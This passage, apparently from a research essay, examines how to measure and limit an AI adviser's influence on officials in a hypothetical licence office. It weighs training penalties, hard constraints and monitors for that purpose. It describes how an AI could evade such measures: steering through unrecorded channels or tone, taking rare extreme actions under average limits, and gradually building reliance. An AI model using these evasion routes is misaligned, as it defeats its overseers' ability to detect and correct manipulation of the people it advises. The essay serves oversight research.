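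Upper bounds exist but need stronger assumptions. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) describes an estimator, vCLUB, that fits a model of how the output depends on the input. The result is an upper bound only if the fitted model meets certain conditions, which are hard to check without knowing how people respond to an AI. The formula for capacity gives another upper bound, the largest divergence from a reference Q. Any Q works, so testers could use silence instead of searching for the best one. They would still have to test every message, which is impossible for an AI that writes free text.

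Engineers can also guarantee an upper bound by design. If the AI can only answer yes or no, and a separate device flips 31.6% of its answers at random, the capacity is 0.1 bits, and nothing the official does with the answer can raise it. This bound requires no experiment, but few offices would want advice this unreliable.

A sample can also miss rare events. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that N samples can miss an event with probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. For example, a review of 100 randomly sampled applications has a 37% chance of missing a lock used on 1% of all applications. They also prove that no lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can usually exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 47 bits for a million samples. This doesn't matter for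 a limit of 0.1 bits, but it does for free text, which can carry hundreds of bits.

Missed events matter far more when measuring capacity than when measuring an average. Suppose testers check 1,000 applications and find no lockouts. They can be 95% confident that the AI locks out fewer than 0.3% of officials, as long as it behaves the same way outside the test. A lock that rare adds at most 0.03 bits to the average. But the testers can't tell from the same records whether the lock exists, and if it does, it adds a full bit of capacity. An average limit is therefore much easier to verify, because it guarantees less.

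Better methods help with parts of this. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) shows that neural estimates can be reliable on synthetic data with as few as 256 samples when a small number of hidden factors link the two variables. Its method adds consistency checks and confidence intervals. For rare behaviour, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger a behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest-risk queries to query sets up to 1,000 times as large. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other rare-event methods that researchers have recently applied to language models. Testers could use all of these methods to estimate how often an AI does something unusual, but not how its behaviour affects people.

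Measuring capacity requires experiments on people, which are expensive. If half of people would vote yes anyway, an experiment needs about 39,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point. Testers must also send the most influential messages anyone can find, including lies and threats. An ethics board is very unlikely to let them send false fire warnings to officials who are deciding real cases. Mock cases avoid the harm, but people may respond differently when nothing depends on their decision.

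### Replacing messages in teams of AI agents

Experiments are easier when the recipient is another AI, because testers can return it to an earlier state. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, study teams of language-model agents that solve maths problems by passing written messages. If the written record contains everything the later agents read, testers can go back to any point in it, replace one message and run the rest of the team again. This is a full causal intervention, and the later agents keep no hidden memory of the original message that could distort the result.

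Their main aim was to work out how much each message contributed to success, but they also measured influence. In a team of three, a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor writes a solution and a Verifier gives the final answer. For each of 150 problems, they sampled four alternative plans and ran the rest of the team four times with each. They define influence as the mutual information between the choice of plan and what follows, at three levels of detail:

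| What testers record | Possible values | Highest possible score with four plans (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Right or wrong | 1 | No average reported |
| Final answer | Any answer | 2 | 0.52 bits on average |
| Full text | Any text | 2 | No estimate |

Each level summarizes the one below it, so the true influence can only stay the same or rise as testers record more detail.

The score for a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit, because mutual information can't exceed the outcome's entropy, and an outcome with two possible values has at most 1 bit. This holds however many messages the AI can choose from and however completely they determine the text. So a rule that capped influence on a yes-or-no ruling at 1 bit would have no effect.

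The coarse measure missed real influence in these teams. In 23 of the 75 problems where the plan had the most influence on the final answer, all four plans had the same success rate, so a measure based on right or wrong would score the plan's influence at zero. Most likely the team failed every time on these problems but gave different wrong answers depending on the plan.

The figure of 0.52 bits is rough because each plan was run only four times, so chance differences between plans are counted as influence. For a yes-or-no outcome, chance alone would add about 0.14 bits on average, and it would add more if there were more possible answers. Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction, but it is approximate. Simple counting would not work at all for the full text. Sixteen runs would almost certainly produce sixteen different texts, each occurring with only one plan, so counting would give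 2 bits even if the agents had ignored the plan.

The alternative plans also came from the Reasoner's ordinary behaviour, so the result is an average over plans it might well have written. A plan designed to mislead the team could have had far more effect.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measures how much more often one agent approves another's proposal when the second agent is instructed to influence the first than when it isn't. Unlike a score in bits, this measure shows the direction of the effect, but it needs an outcome with an obvious direction, such as approval.

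### Penalty, constraint or monitor

Developers could subtract the measure from an AI's reward during training, forbid the AI to exceed a limit, or watch the measure while the AI is in use.

| Use | Measure that suits it | Estimate needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | Mutual information | One the AI can't learn to fool | Rare or constant steering costs little |
| Hard constraint | Capacity | Upper bound | Blocks good advice too |
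| Monitoring | Mutual information | Lower bound, for raising an alarm | A low reading proves little |

A penalty subtracts λ from the AI's score for each bit of specificity. Lindner and colleagues explain that λ can stand for an implied constraint, because the best behaviour under a penalty can also be the best behaviour under some limit. In the licence office, though, a penalty can give the wrong policy the highest score. Suppose the AI scores 1 point for each right decision, and specificity is measured on the recommendations it actually makes. SERVING scores 1 − 2λ. STEERING scores 0.25, because it is right a quarter of the time and has no penalty. SERVING is therefore best when λ is below 0.375, and STEERING is best when λ is above it. No value of λ makes the AI choose a policy with 1 bit of specificity.

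A penalty on an average also does little to deter rare extreme actions. An action worth 1,000 points that the AI takes one time in 1,000 adds one point to the average reward, but at most 0.011 bits to the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a common way of training language models. Developers reward the model for responses that a learned reward model rates highly, and penalise its average divergence from an earlier version of itself. If extremely high ratings are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies achieve an average rating as high as you like with a divergence as close to zero as you like. When the high ratings are errors, these policies may be no more useful than the earlier version.

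Kwa and colleagues agree that bounding the reward, or making sure that extreme values are very rare, prevents the problem. They also found that two open reward models mostly seemed to have light tails. In one calculation, if 1% of outputs were the highest-rated text they could find, the divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average reward would rise by only 0.026. This is decent evidence about those two models, but it is less reassuring for an AI whose reward comes from money or votes, where a single success can be worth a great deal.

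Penalising capacity instead wouldn't change which message the AI sends, since capacity doesn't depend on behaviour. Capacity works better as a hard constraint on the AI's options, which holds whatever the AI's reward is. A limit on an average lacks this advantage, because an AI that wants to break the spirit of the rule can stay below the limit most of the time and exceed it on the occasions that matter most. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model of this, in which an AI under a fixed divergence limit gets more reward by making its exploits more severe and either using them less often or letting the quality of its other responses fall.

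Monitoring requires the least from the estimate because it needs only a reliable lower bound. If that bound is above the limit, the AI has broken the limit, and someone should investigate. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest using a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the AI's reward. However, an alarm comes after the influence has begun, which is too late to prevent a permanent lock. Monitoring also works only while nobody trains the AI on the result, which is why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against rewarding an AI for their statistic on people's power.

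For an adviser like the one in the licence office, the most defensible approach is to put a hard constraint on a few dangerous options, such as the lock, and monitor the rest. This is because a cap on everything the AI says restricts good advice more than bad.

### Optimising against the measure

An AI rewarded for a low score may learn to lower the score without influencing people any less. It doesn't need to understand the measure to do this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour lowers the score.

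An AI can stay under the limit by influencing things that testers don't record. If they record only which licence the office issues, the AI can instead influence the conditions attached to the licence, or which applications the official reads first. Testers can record more, but then the measure also counts influence on trivial details, and estimates get worse as the record gets longer.

The estimator has similar blind spots. A critic that detects influence through recommendations may miss influence through tone, and training against a fixed critic would then favour influence through tone. Testers can keep retraining the critic, or search for the influence it misses. Politis and Pappas cite work on image privacy by Smith and colleagues, who found between 1.16 and 6.59 times as much leakage when the attack adapted to the defence. Any score from a fixed test could be too low for the same reason.

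Time horizons matter because influence can build up slowly. Ten messages with a capacity of 0.1 bits each can carry 1 bit in total, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a shift of up to 59 percentage points. Testers can set a limit for the whole relationship and divide it among the messages, though an adviser with 1,000 messages a year would have very little capacity for each.

Dividing the limit doesn't help if early messages change how people respond to later ones. Oberman shows that an adviser can build up a person's reliance by recommending what they were going to do anyway. These messages change no decisions, so a check on each message's effect would not detect them at any threshold. Suppose an official follows the AI one time in ten and otherwise picks each of four options equally often. The recommendation then has a capacity of 0.02 bits. If harmless, agreeable advice leads the official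 to follow the AI every time, the capacity rises to 2 bits. Testers could detect the change by occasionally sending a recommendation that differs from the official's own plan and checking whether the official follows it. They would have to repeat the test, because a certificate from the first month may no longer be valid by the end of the year.

To measure delayed effects, testers must also decide what to assume the AI does after the action they are measuring. Turner and colleagues' penalty assumes that it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent could then jump but not plan its landing, and suggest assuming that it continues with its current policy. For an adviser, the measurement would then include the follow-up messages that make a first message effective.

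The baseline can also hide influence, as when testers compare STEERING's advice with its usual advice. They can prevent this by fixing the baseline in advance, for instance from decisions the office made before it had an AI. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar idea, which nobody had implemented when they wrote in 2021. It uses a divergence to compare the probabilities of outcomes under the AI's actions with those under a baseline.

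Suppose that officials in the licence office, deciding alone, chose each option a quarter of the time overall. STEERING then diverges from the reference by 2 bits, because every decision is now a full licence, while SERVING diverges by zero. This is much better than a score that ranked them the other way round. But SCRAMBLING also diverges by zero, because it gets every case wrong while issuing each kind of licence as often as before. To detect SCRAMBLING, testers would need a separate reference for each purpose. SERVING would then have a positive score too, because it corrects mistakes that officials used to make.
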